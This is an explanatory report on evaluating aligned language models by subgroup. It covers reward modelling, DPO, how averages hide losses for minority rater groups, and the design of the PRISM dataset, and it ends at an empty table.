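# Evaluating aligned language models by subgroup: what average preference scores show and hide

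## Human feedback, scores and groups of raters

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text. Developers then train them further to give responses that people find useful and acceptable. Much of this further training, called alignment to human preferences, relies on feedback. People compare responses and say which they prefer, and training then makes the model produce more responses like the preferred ones. Developers usually judge the outcome by an average, such as how often people prefer the new model's response to an older model's. An evaluation by subgroup breaks this average down to measure how well the model does for particular groups of people or in particular kinds of conversation.

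This report calls the people who give feedback raters, though many papers call them annotators or participants. Training a model on their feedback is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook that is still being updated, describes RLHF as one of several training stages in current models, alongside training on example answers and on problems with checkable solutions. AI systems now supply some of the feedback too. Academic work finds that AI-made preference data performs about as well as human data, but according to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

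### From one choice to a reward

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks whether companies should be allowed to use AI to screen job applicants. The rater sees two responses, one that stresses efficiency and one that stresses fairness. Suppose the rater picks the one that stresses fairness. That choice is one comparison, meaning one rater's judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better.

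Developers collect comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The judgement is only relative, so one response can win even when both are right or both are wrong. In many interfaces, raters also record how strong their preference is, for instance on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale with no tie. Developers commonly reduce these answers to a binary signal before training, as Lambert notes, which leaves a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one.

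To learn from such records, developers need a model of how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score, its reward r, and makes the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B a logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a 50% probability that raters choose A. The probability rises to about 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and 95% if it is higher by 3. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, because the formula uses only the difference between rewards. That difference describes how consistently raters choose A, not how much the choice matters to them.

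A reward model estimates r. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons. Suppose the reward model gives the efficiency response 1.0 and the fairness response 0.5. It then assigns a probability of only 38% to the rater's choice of the fairness response, and the next training step raises that response's reward relative to the other's.

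The reward model then replaces the raters. The language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty, scaled by a parameter β, keeps the language model from drifting too far from the reference model, which is normally the language model as it was before this stage.

### DPO and its implicit reward

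Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from a known result: for any reward function, there is a formula for the language model that best balances reward against the penalty. Write π(y) for the probability this model gives to a response y, and π₀(y) for the probability the reference model gives it. Then π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

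r(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z

Z is a normalising constant, far too expensive to compute, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels. What is left is a training loss that contains nothing but the probabilities of two language models:

−log σ( β log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)) )

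The quantity β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) is the implicit reward. It is positive if training has made a response more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if less probable. With β at 0.1, a common setting, a response that has become ten times as probable has an implicit reward of about 0.23. In the job-screening example, DPO raises the probability of the fairness response relative to that of the efficiency response, and it takes a larger step when the implicit reward currently gives the efficiency response the higher value. DPO therefore still fits a reward function, which it stores inside the language model, so whatever is true of fitting a single reward to many people's comparisons is also true of DPO.

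### Four scores

Developers can test a model on comparisons kept out of training. They can also have it write new responses and get those judged. Common scores differ mainly in which of these tests they are based on.

| Score | Definition | Computed from | New human judgements? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cardinal rating | A number that a rater gives to a single response, for instance from 1 to 5 | The model's own new responses | Yes |
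| Win rate | Share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the model's response to a baseline's | New responses from both models | Yes, unless an AI judge replaces the raters |
| Preference accuracy | Share of comparisons in which the model or reward model ranks the preferred response higher | Existing comparisons | No |
| Preference margin | Log-probability the model gives to the preferred response, minus the log-probability it gives to the rejected one | Existing comparisons | No |

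An AI judge is a language model that evaluates responses in place of human raters. Imai and colleagues, for example, drew 425 test examples from each of their datasets and had GPT-4-Turbo choose between the trained model's response and the response from the same model before preference training. This is cheap, and earlier work found that such win rates track human judgements closely overall. But no member of any group took part, so the win rate reflects a group's preferences only as far as the AI judge can reproduce them.

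Preference accuracy and preference margin are based on what particular people chose. Suppose this rater chose the fairness response, and the model gives it a log-probability of −60 and the efficiency response −64. The margin for the comparison is +4, and it counts as a correct ranking. However, both scores measure how the model ranks existing responses, often written by other models. This is not quite the same as measuring whether the rater would like the model's own responses.

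The mean margin can also rise without any change in accuracy. Accuracy counts each comparison only as right or wrong, while a margin has no upper limit, so the mean can rise because the model has grown more confident about pairs it already ranked correctly. Response length also affects margins. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens (the word fragments a model processes and generates), and each token can only lower it, so a rater who likes long answers will tend to get smaller margins than one who likes short ones.

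The preference margin is easy to confuse with the difference in DPO's implicit reward, which also accounts for the reference model. If the reference model gave the two responses log-probabilities of −58 and −65, training made the fairness response less probable and the efficiency response more probable. The margin is still +4, but the implicit reward is higher for the response the rater rejected. This comparison therefore counts as correct when preference accuracy is computed from the model's probabilities and as wrong when it is computed from implicit rewards. Anyone comparing accuracies across papers should check which method each paper uses.

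### Three kinds of subgroup

A subgroup is a set of raters or conversations that an evaluator scores separately.

Demographic subgroups are the most familiar. Imai and colleagues divide raters by age, gender, education and employment status, which they can do because one of their datasets, PRISM, records these attributes. In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) consider such attributes most defensible for defining and auditing a population, and much less so for inferring what any member of a group believes. People of the same age or education disagree a great deal. Dividing raters more finely does not easily solve this problem, since a group defined by age, gender and religion together may contain very few raters.

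A value group is a set of people who say they value similar things or who judge responses in similar ways. For example, raters who consistently prefer brief answers form a value group, whatever their age. To find these groups, an evaluator needs either a questionnaire or enough comparisons from each rater to see a pattern.

In PRISM, some conversations have no set theme, some concern the rater's values and some concern a controversial subject. These types do not divide the raters into groups, because the same rater can appear under all three.

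Comparing demographic or value groups requires a dataset that records which rater gave each score, and many datasets do not. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that HelpSteer2, a public feedback dataset, comes with scores combined across raters and no rater identities. Nobody can recover these groups from such data. Datasets that keep several raters' separate labels for the same item are scarce. Conversation types are easier to recover because they can often be identified from the prompt.

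### Why one reward follows the largest group

A standard reward model takes the prompt and the responses as input, but not who the rater is. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show that when groups disagree, the preference in the pooled data is a sum of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. The training loss is lowest when the reward model reproduces that weighted sum.

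If 80% of the comparisons between the two responses about screening job applicants come from people who choose efficiency nine times out of ten, and 20% from people who choose it one time in ten, the pooled preference for efficiency is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. The best-fitting reward model then gives the efficiency response a lead of about 1.05. That ranking agrees with 90% of the larger group's choices and 10% of the smaller group's. The smaller group loses nothing on prompts where the groups agree. More data in the same proportions would only make the estimate of 74% more precise. These proportions are based on comparisons, not people, so a rater who submits fifty comparisons counts fifty times.

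Having more at stake doesn't give a small group much more influence either. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the rater's identity "hidden context" because it affects the feedback but never reaches the reward model. They imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but greatly harms the students who depend on it.

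Suppose 80% of users gain 1 unit when the chatbot leaves the grant out, and the other 20% lose 10. The average user is then worse off by 1.2 units, yet 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that a reward fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, which here means the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. Borda count measures how often people prefer a response but captures little of how much they care. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) argue that a single model for a mixed population should follow the average reward across types of user, and show that learning this average requires additional information about the raters. Imai and colleagues trace a similar problem to DPO's single β, under which common but weakly held preferences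 can outweigh rare but strong ones.

Experiments with artificial groups also show reward models favouring the larger group. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different tastes and trained one reward model on the mixture. With equal numbers, preference accuracy was 0.668 for one group and 0.704 for the other. When the first group outnumbered the second by two to one, the second group's accuracy fell to 0.488, and at ten to one it was 0.42, both below chance. Most of the drop occurred at two to one, so even a group that makes up a third of users can be poorly served. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, report a wider gap on a dataset in which they assigned 15% of users to uncommon preference types. A standard reward model reached 78.76% accuracy for the majority and 31.47% for the minority. The minority's preferences could be learned, since one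 method that also gave the reward model the user's identity reached 69.67% for them. Two other personalised methods stayed below 34%.

In both experiments the researchers built the groups to disagree, so the results confirm the mechanism but say little about the size of the gaps among real raters. They do show that an average can hide large gaps. Zhao and colleagues' standard reward model scored 71.67% overall, which gives no sign of the 31.47%. In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment, weighting each group's accuracy by its share of users gives an overall accuracy of 0.686 with equal groups and 0.689 at a ratio of ten to one, even though the smaller group's accuracy falls by 28 percentage points.

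A model can have a perfect overall score and still misrepresent each group. Wu and Bodhwani describe two groups of equal size, where one favours an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' views matches the overall 50–50 split exactly but is badly wrong about both.

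## How an average can hide a group's loss

In Wu and Bodhwani's example, the model is equally wrong about both groups, and it may never have been more accurate. It represents both poorly, even though neither group fares worse than the other or than it did under an earlier version of the model. Whether a group has suffered a loss depends on what an evaluator compares its score with. Four comparisons are common, and a group can do badly in one and well in the others.

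### Four meanings of loss

The easiest comparison is between a group's score and other groups' scores, since one evaluation supplies both, but the model isn't the only possible cause of a lower score. If the members of a group split 60–40 on every pair of responses, no single ranking of those responses can agree with more than 60% of their choices. For a group whose members nearly always agree, the limit is much higher. Chakraborty and colleagues define a measure that allows for this, the alignment gap. It is the value a group would get from a model trained only for that group, minus the value it gets from the shared model, both calculated with the group's own reward function. Measuring it requires training an extra model for every group.

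A group may also score lower than it did before training. The baseline is then the earlier model, ideally tested with the same people and prompts. In an experiment with simulated users, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a language model on feedback in which one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, then had GPT-4 compare its responses with those of the starting model. On three datasets, the trained model won 54–56% of the time when judged by the larger group's tastes but only 45–46% when judged by the smaller group's, so training had made the model worse for the smaller group. On one dataset the two win rates average 50.5%, which would suggest that training had changed almost nothing. The test used only 50 prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern was the same on all three datasets.

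A group may score as well as everyone else, and better than before, yet still prefer another available model. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in votes from LMArena, a public site where people compare two models' responses to their own prompts. They grouped the votes by prompt language. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two language groups picked at random (with larger groups more likely to be picked) favoured different models 42–47% of the time. For example, non-English groups much preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash to Opus 4 Thinking, although Opus 4 Thinking was the stronger model overall.

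Pairwise totals are not always enough to detect this kind of loss. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two populations of users who rank six models, a to f. In the first, 60% of users rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in the opposite order. The leaderboard puts a, b and c on top, although 40% of users like those three least. In the second, every user's favourite is a, b or c, but the result for every pair of models is the same as in the first, so the standard leaderboard is identical.

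To tell them apart, Haghtalab and colleagues use a criterion called local stability. A list of the top k models is locally stable if, for every model left off the list, at most 1/k of users prefer it to everything on the list. In the first population, 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all of a, b and c, so the top three fail. In simulations based on LMArena votes, the top four and top five models in the usual Bradley–Terry ranking failed when users interested in the same kind of prompt agreed closely, and passed when their tastes varied widely. The criterion protects only large groups, so a list of three could be locally stable even if a quarter of users disliked every model on it.

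The last kind of loss is misrepresentation, where a model's answers differ from those the group's members give, for instance in a survey. This loss doesn't depend on whether people like the model's responses.

### What a model should do when people disagree

How to measure misrepresentation depends on what the model is supposed to do. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three aims for a model whose users hold different values. Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. Steerable pluralism means faithfully adopting a particular perspective when asked. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as people in a chosen population do.

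Wu and Bodhwani illustrate these aims by asking whether a city should expand its car-free streets. A model that covers the range of views would describe the cases for broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and keeping current access. A steerable model told to put people with limited mobility first would reason consistently from that priority. If 50%, 30% and 20% of residents hold the three positions, a distributional model would give them in those proportions.

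A group can lose out under each aim, and the measures differ:

- For covering views, Wu and Bodhwani define coverage as the share of people's actual views that the model includes, and validity as the share of the model's views that people actually hold. A model can increase its coverage simply by listing more positions, so coverage means little without validity.
- For following a perspective, the evaluator measures how far the model's answers are from the group's, first without the instruction and then with it. Steering has worked if the distance shrinks. A large change in the answers proves nothing, because the model may have moved towards a stereotype of the group.
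- For matching answers, a simple measure is total variation distance: add up the absolute differences between the model's and the group's probabilities for each answer, then halve the sum. If 70%, 20% and 10% of a group choose three answers and the model gives them 70%, 30% and 0% of the time, the distance is only 0.1. Yet the model never gives the answer that one member in ten would choose.

Win rates and preference accuracy record which responses people like, so they measure none of these aims directly. Sorensen and colleagues point out that people tend to favour assertive answers, which may push models away from laying out several views. They also compared models' answers with international survey results before and after alignment. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.43 to 0.56 (0 is a perfect match), and nearly all the other models tested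 also moved further from the human answers. Some of this may only reflect how confident aligned models are. *LLM-as-a-Demographic (2026)* notes that spread-out predictions tend to score better against spread-out human answers even if they match the group no better. As a check, it measures how often the model picks the group's most common answer, which doesn't depend on the spread.

### Micro, macro and worst-group scores

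Whatever the score, somebody has to combine the groups' results. Let there be G groups that supply N comparisons in total, with group g supplying n(g) of them and scoring s(g). The usual summaries are:

micro average = [n(1)·s(1) + … + n(G)·s(G)] / N

macro average = [s(1) + … + s(G)] / G

worst-group score = the smallest of s(1), …, s(G)

gap = the largest of s(1), …, s(G) minus the smallest

The micro average gives every comparison equal weight, so prolific raters have more influence on it. *Who Defines "Best"? (2026)* warns that rankings from pooled preferences may reflect the values of the more active or dominant groups. The weights used for "average accuracy" also vary. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets (2025)* weights each group by its share of the training data, which can differ from its share of the test data.

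The macro average gives every group equal weight. The worst-group score became a common target in machine learning through work on classifiers. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts (2019)* describes networks that were highly accurate on average but consistently failed on atypical groups. A modified training method raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks while keeping average accuracy high. Work on language model alignment now uses both measures. *APPA (2026)*, for example, averages each group's score over all test questions, then reports the mean and the minimum across groups.

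The four hypothetical cases below show what each summary can miss.

### Dilution

Two groups supply 900 and 100 comparisons. Before training, the model ranks the preferred response higher in 60% of each group's comparisons.

| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, group with 900 comparisons | 60% | 70% |
| Accuracy, group with 100 comparisons | 60% | 50% |
| Micro average | 60% | 68% |
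| Macro average | 60% | 60% |
| Worst-group score | 60% | 50% |
| Gap | 0 points | 20 points |

The number of correct rankings rises from 600 to 680, so the micro average improves by 8 points even though accuracy for the smaller group is now at chance level. The smaller group has little effect on this average. If its accuracy had fallen to zero, the micro average would still have risen, to 63%.

The worst-group score and the gap both show the loss. The macro average shows no progress, but it doesn't reveal the loss either, because the larger group's gain exactly offsets the smaller group's loss. If the larger group had reached 72%, the macro average would have risen too. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas that runs from the plain average to the minimum, where a parameter α sets how much extra weight low scores get. At α = 0 the formula gives the macro average, which is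 60% both before and after training. At α = 1 it gives the geometric mean, which falls from 60% to 59.2%, and as α grows without limit the result approaches the worst-group score of 50%. In this example, then, any extra weight on low scores makes the model look worse after training than before.

The choice of average also changes which conclusion published results support. In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment on reward models, "total" accuracy falls from 0.686 when the two groups are equal in size to 0.568 when one is ten times larger. That total is the unweighted mean of the two groups' accuracies, and weighting them by group size removes the decline.

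Comparing every group's score before and after training is the surest way to detect this kind of loss. Sorensen and colleagues use the economists' term "Pareto improvement" for a change that makes at least one thing better and nothing worse. The trained model in this example is not a Pareto improvement across groups, whatever its average score, because it leaves one group worse off.

### Cancellation

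An average can mislead even when groups are the same size. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, two equal-sized groups choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the model swaps these probabilities, which leaves the average at 0.5.

The total variation distance is 0 for the pooled answers. It is ½(|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) = 0.6 in the first group and the same in the second. The model overestimates support for A in one group by as much as it underestimates it in the other.

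A model that ignored the groups and always answered 50–50 would also have a pooled distance of 0, but its error would be 0.3 for each group. A model that represented both groups perfectly would have the same pooled distance and no error for either group. The pooled distance therefore can't distinguish these two models from the first, whose error is 0.6 for each group.

Opposite errors cancel when an evaluator pools the answers before measuring the error. If the evaluator measures the error in each group first, both errors are 0.6, and so are their micro average, macro average and worst-group score. Any error that can be positive or negative, such as the difference between predicted and actual ratings, can also cancel when averaged across groups. Averaging its absolute value prevents this.

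### Scale

A few large preference margins can dominate a mean. A model with margins of +10, −1, −1, −1 and −1 on five comparisons has a mean margin of +1.2, but it ranks the responses correctly only once, for an accuracy of 20%. A second model with a margin of +1 on all five has a lower mean, +1, but an accuracy of 100%.

The problem shows up in accuracy and in the median margin, which is −1 for the first model and +1 for the second. Switching to a macro average doesn't help. If the five numbers were the mean margins of five groups, the macro average would be +1.2 even though the model favoured the rejected responses in four of the groups. This matters for studies such as that of Imai and colleagues, who compare micro and macro averages of margins.

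Accuracy counts a margin of +0.1 the same as a margin of +5, so a group's margins could shrink almost to zero without changing its accuracy. An evaluator who reports only accuracy or only the average margin can therefore miss a loss that the other score would show.

Sorensen and colleagues caution that the values people report may not be comparable on one scale. For example, if members of one group rarely give more than 4 out of 5, their lower mean rating doesn't show that they are less satisfied. A drop in the same people's ratings after the model's training is better evidence of lower satisfaction, because their rating habits affect both measurements.

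### Composition

Groups may also give a model different kinds of prompts. In this example, 80% of group A's prompts are neutral and 20% are controversial, while group B's proportions are reversed.

| | Neutral prompts | Controversial prompts | All prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 80% | 50% | 74% |
| Group B | 82% | 52% | 58% |

The model does 2 points better for group B on both kinds of prompt, yet B's overall score is 16 points lower, because B's score comes mostly from the harder kind. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Lerman (2017) warns in *Computational Social Scientist Beware* that it is a particular risk in data on human behaviour, which usually come from subgroups that differ in both size and behaviour.

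None of the summaries above removes the problem. Under the worst-group score, B even appears to be the group the model handles badly. A separate score for each kind of conversation exposes the problem, as does an overall score that gives both groups the same mix. With half of each kind, A scores 65% and B 67%. The 58% still describes how the model performs for B in practice if B's members really do ask mostly about controversial subjects, but it isn't evidence that the model handles the same kinds of prompt worse for B than for A.

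A difference in the mix of prompts can make a group seem disadvantaged when it isn't, and it can also hide a real loss. Suppose a group's accuracy falls from 80% to 78% on neutral prompts and from 50% to 48% on controversial ones. If half its prompts were neutral in the first test and 80% in the second, its overall accuracy would rise from 65% to 72%. Using the same prompts in both tests prevents this.

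*Intra-Fairness Dynamics (2026)* examines whether reducing an aligned language model's bias about one attribute makes its bias about others worse. The analysis showed no sign of harm when all contexts were pooled. When they were separated, however, bias about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability had worsened significantly in ambiguous contexts.

Splitting the data can also mislead. *The Inverse Simpson Paradox (2008)* starts from a case in which a university division admits 41 of 100 men and 29 of 100 women, and points out that someone who wants to reverse the comparison can look for a split that does so. One easily constructed split puts 42 men, 41 of them admitted, in one category with 28 admitted women, and everyone else in another. Women now have the higher admission rate in both categories (100% to 98%, and 1% to 0%), but only because the categories were based on the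 outcomes. A split deserves attention if there was a reason for it before anyone saw the results, as there was for splitting by department in the well-known dispute over admissions at Berkeley. In a preference evaluation, that means choosing the types of conversation before computing any scores.

### Weaknesses of macro averages and worst-group scores

A macro average depends on how the evaluator divides raters into groups. Wu and Bodhwani make this point about combining the outputs of several models with equal weights, where splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence although nobody's opinion has changed. The same arithmetic applies to scores. In the dilution example, dividing the larger group into three age bands, each with 300 comparisons and 70% accuracy, raises the macro average after training from 60% to 65%, even though the model's predictions are the same. The micro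 average stays at 68% however the evaluator divides the raters. Equal weights also give a very small group's score, including its sampling error, as much influence as any other group's.

A worst-group score reflects only the lowest-scoring group, and which group that is can change. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, tested different instructions for a language model detecting toxic comments in six languages. The model initially did worst in Amharic. One set of instructions raised its accuracy in Amharic by 6.1 percentage points, but its accuracy in German fell slightly, within the range of chance, and German became the lowest-scoring language. The worst-group score therefore rose by only 2.4 points. Another set raised accuracy in Amharic by less (5.5 points) but raised the worst-group score by more (3.4 points). The better set depends on whether the evaluator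 wants to help the group that started out worst or to raise the lowest score.

This error is always in the same direction. The new minimum can't be higher than the new score of the group that started out worst, so the gain in the worst-group score can't exceed that group's own gain. Marchenko and Somov recommend reporting both gains. Their tasks have right answers, unlike most preference comparisons, but the argument holds for any score.

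They also found that the worst-group score is sensitive to the number of groups. In a test of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, 17 of 22 sets of optimised instructions significantly improved accuracy on the whole test. When the researchers split the same examples into ten random groups and used the lowest group's score, none of the gains was significant. The instructions worked just as well as before, but each group's score was based on only a tenth of the data.

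The worst-group score can also rise while another group loses. If three groups go from 50%, 70% and 80% to 52%, 55% and 80%, the worst-group score rises by 2 points, but the middle group's score falls by 15. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups can also mislead, because it closes when the best-served group falls to the level of the worst.

Wu and Bodhwani conclude that no single way of averaging is right for every purpose and that evaluators should choose one based on the claim they want to make. That choice can determine which model wins. In Khalaf and colleagues' analysis of LMArena votes, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model on average but left a significant gap for some languages. Choosing at random among four models, with suitable probabilities, raised the lowest win rate for any group but modestly reduced win rates for the groups that had been doing best.

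## How PRISM links ratings to the people who gave them

A prompt shows which language its author writes in, so researchers can group LMArena votes by language, but it rarely shows the author's age, religion or values. To compare groups by those traits, an evaluator needs data that link each rating to facts about the rater. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) provide such data in PRISM, a public dataset described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. To their knowledge, it was the first to link preference ratings to detailed survey answers. Their paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

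In late 2023, 1,500 participants born in 75 countries filled in a survey. Of these, 1,396 then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored 68,371 responses. The whole task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour.

Earlier feedback came from far fewer people. For one of Anthropic's first assistants, 28 raters, all living in the United States, supplied more than 80% of the feedback. *How we can better align Large Language Models with diverse humans* (Kirk and Hale, 2024) describes a user who asks for help planning a wedding. The model is likely to suggest a white dress and roses, although weddings look different elsewhere. In the same article, Bertie Vidgen, who worked on PRISM, argues that people should ask whom a model has been aligned to, not just whether it is aligned.

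### The survey

Participants completed the survey first, so they stated their preferences before seeing any model responses. It began by asking about their experience with language models. About 84% had used one, directly or through another product, and 10% were not familiar with them at all. Later questions covered age, gender, education, employment, marital status, English proficiency, and countries of birth and residence.

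Participants described their ethnicity and religion in their own words, because no fixed list suits people from dozens of countries. They used 264 different descriptions of ethnicity and 137 of religion. The researchers had GPT-4-Turbo sort these into groups, then checked the results by hand. The model had made some mistakes, such as classing people who wrote "American" as white. Demographic groups can therefore depend on how someone codes the descriptions. The original descriptions are in the dataset, so an analyst who disagrees with the categories can make new ones.

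Two open questions covered values more directly. One asked participants to describe their core beliefs and guiding principles, and many mentioned honesty, hard work and empathy. The other asked them to write instructions that an AI model should always follow, including anything it should never do. Many wanted factual, accurate answers. Their wishes conflicted on other points. When participants could name further behaviours that mattered to them, some asked for a model that sounds human and others for one that never pretends to be human.

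Participants also rated the importance of eight behaviours on a slider from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The software stored the slider's position as a number from 0 to 100 but hid the number so that participants wouldn't anchor on it.

| It is important that the model… | Mean | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| is helpful and relevant | 89 | 14 |
| is factual and informative | 89 | 16 |
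| writes well and coherently | 87 | 16 |
| is safe | 80 | 25 |
| summarises several viewpoints | 76 | 20 |
| is creative and inspiring | 70 | 22 |
| learns from conversations and feels personal | 68 | 25 |
| reflects my values or cultural perspectives | 54 | 26 |

Participants largely agreed that helpfulness, factuality and fluency matter. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their values. Safety had a high mean rating but almost as wide a spread as values did, so a substantial minority cared much less about it than average.

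The answers about values form something close to a bell curve around the middle of the scale, so splitting participants at 50 would put many people with nearly identical answers into different groups. The question also measures how much people want a model to share their values, not what those values are. A devout Christian and a committed atheist could both answer 90. To separate them, an analyst would have to use their religion or what they wrote about their beliefs.

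### The conversations

Kirk and colleagues asked each rater to hold six conversations, two of each type:

- In an unguided conversation, the rater could talk about anything.
- In a values-guided conversation, the rater chose something personally important, perhaps to do with work, religion, family, politics or culture.
- In a controversy-guided conversation, the rater chose a subject that people in their community, culture or country would disagree about.

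The researchers wanted subjects on which people were likely to differ, with ordinary requests as a baseline. Raters otherwise wrote whatever prompts they liked. Not everyone kept to the quota, and the dataset contains 3,113 unguided conversations, 2,460 values-guided and 2,438 controversy-guided. For analyses that need equal numbers, the researchers marked a balanced subset of about 6,700 conversations from 1,246 raters.

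Each conversation then went through the same steps:

1. The rater wrote an opening prompt, and the software sent it to four of the 21 models, chosen at random. The rater didn't know which models they were. If a model failed or took more than 30 seconds, the rater saw fewer responses.
2. The rater scored each response on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". The software stored a score from 1 to 100, again without displaying it. No guidelines defined a good response, because the researchers wanted the rater's own opinion.
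3. The model with the highest score stayed for the rest of the conversation, with ties broken at random. From the second turn on, it wrote two responses to each message, and the rater scored both. The rater had to continue for at least one more turn, and conversations averaged 3.4 turns.
4. At the end, the rater went back to the top-scoring opening response. They rated how well it did on seven of the survey's eight behaviours, and how much each had influenced their choice. The eighth, personalisation, didn't apply because the models weren't personalised.
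5. The rater wrote a few sentences about what was good, bad or missing in the conversation.

Scores from 1 to 100 hold more information than a simple choice. Researchers can derive a ranking from the scores but can't recover the scores from a ranking. The scores also show whether a rater found four responses equally poor or equally good.

About 30,000 of the scores come from opening turns, where people rated responses from different models. The other 38,000 or so come from later turns, where they rated two responses from the model they had already picked, and these scores are higher and closer together. A model's average score over all turns therefore gives extra weight to people who liked it from the start. To compare models, an analyst should use only the opening turns.

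The ratings in step 4 let researchers check whether people choose responses for the reasons they give in a survey, and the match is weak. Kirk and colleagues correlated the importance that participants had assigned to each behaviour with its average influence on their choices, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.30 for safety, 0.26 for reflecting the rater's values and 0.15 for factuality. The figure for factuality may be low partly because nearly everyone rated it as important, which leaves little variation to correlate. The researchers also suggest that people may find it hard to state preferences in the abstract, or may care about safety but never raise a subject where it matters. Whatever the cause, value groups based on the survey may look quite different from those based on how people judge responses.

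### How one record can serve several groupings

PRISM stores the survey answers in one file and the conversations in another. Each participant has a random identifier that appears in both, so an analyst can match every score to the survey answers of the person who gave it.

Marta, an invented participant, is 58, retired and Christian, and was born in Chile, where she still lives. She gave 85 to the statement that a model should reflect her values, and in her instructions for an AI she asked for short answers and no moralising. In a controversy-guided conversation, she asks whether assisted dying should be legal. She rates model A's response 81, B's 74, C's 52 and D's 30.

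Those four scores produce six comparisons: A beats B, C and D, B beats C and D, and C beats D. Suppose an evaluator tests a reward model that puts B first, followed by A, C and D. It gets five of the six right, for a preference accuracy of 83%. The evaluator can count the same six results in any of these groups:

| Grouping | Marta's group |
| --- | --- |
| Region of birth | Latin America and the Caribbean |
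| Age | 55–64 |
| Religion | Christian |
| Stated preference | People who rate value alignment above 75 |
| Written instructions | People who ask for short answers |
| Conversation type | Controversy-guided |

The reward model's overall accuracy is the same whichever grouping the evaluator uses, but its accuracy for each group can vary a great deal. Trying different groupings requires no new ratings. PRISM has no ready-made category for people who want short answers, but an analyst could create one by reading the instructions, years after the ratings were collected. In HelpSteer2, which has no rater identities, even grouping by age would be impossible.

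Marta's conversations are in more than one row of the table. If she also asked for a soup recipe in an unguided conversation, her scores for that conversation would count towards a different conversation type but the same age group. Because all her scores come from one person, an evaluator learns less about Chileans from six of Marta's conversations than from one conversation each from six Chileans.

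Such detailed records also carry a privacy risk. The researchers replaced Prolific's worker numbers with random identifiers. They also checked by hand the 167 participant texts that software had flagged for personal information, and found none. The terms of use forbid attempts to identify anyone. But several countries of birth have only one participant, and the file includes that person's age, religion and personal beliefs. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that some risk remains.

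### Who took part

The researchers recruited everyone through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants had to be fluent in English and, according to their Prolific profiles, live in the country where they were born. The researchers added the second rule to keep expatriates from representing a country's residents, but 12% of participants later reported living outside their country of birth.

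For the United States and the United Kingdom, Prolific offered samples matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. The researchers opened 300 places in each country, the smallest number for which Prolific guaranteed a representative sample. Two cyberattacks interrupted some participants' sessions. Prolific gave some of these participants' places to others, but the original participants came back to finish, so the totals reached 386 in the US and 341 in the UK.

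Kirk and colleagues compared these samples with recent census data and found some imbalances. They then selected participants again to fit the census more closely, which gave samples of 230 people for the US and 243 for the UK. The new US sample still has too many white participants, and the new UK sample has too few people over 65. Combinations of characteristics were especially hard to match. For example, a sample of 300 in proportion to the census would include 0.83 Black women aged 18 to 24, and the researchers had no Asian women aged 45 to 54 to select.

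Elsewhere, they recruited country by country, capping the number of participants from each country and balancing men and women where possible. Without the caps, the countries with the most workers on Prolific would have dominated their regions. The caps couldn't help in Africa, because all 6,584 eligible workers there lived in South Africa.

The main groups have these sizes:

| Characteristic | Number of participants |
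| --- | --- |
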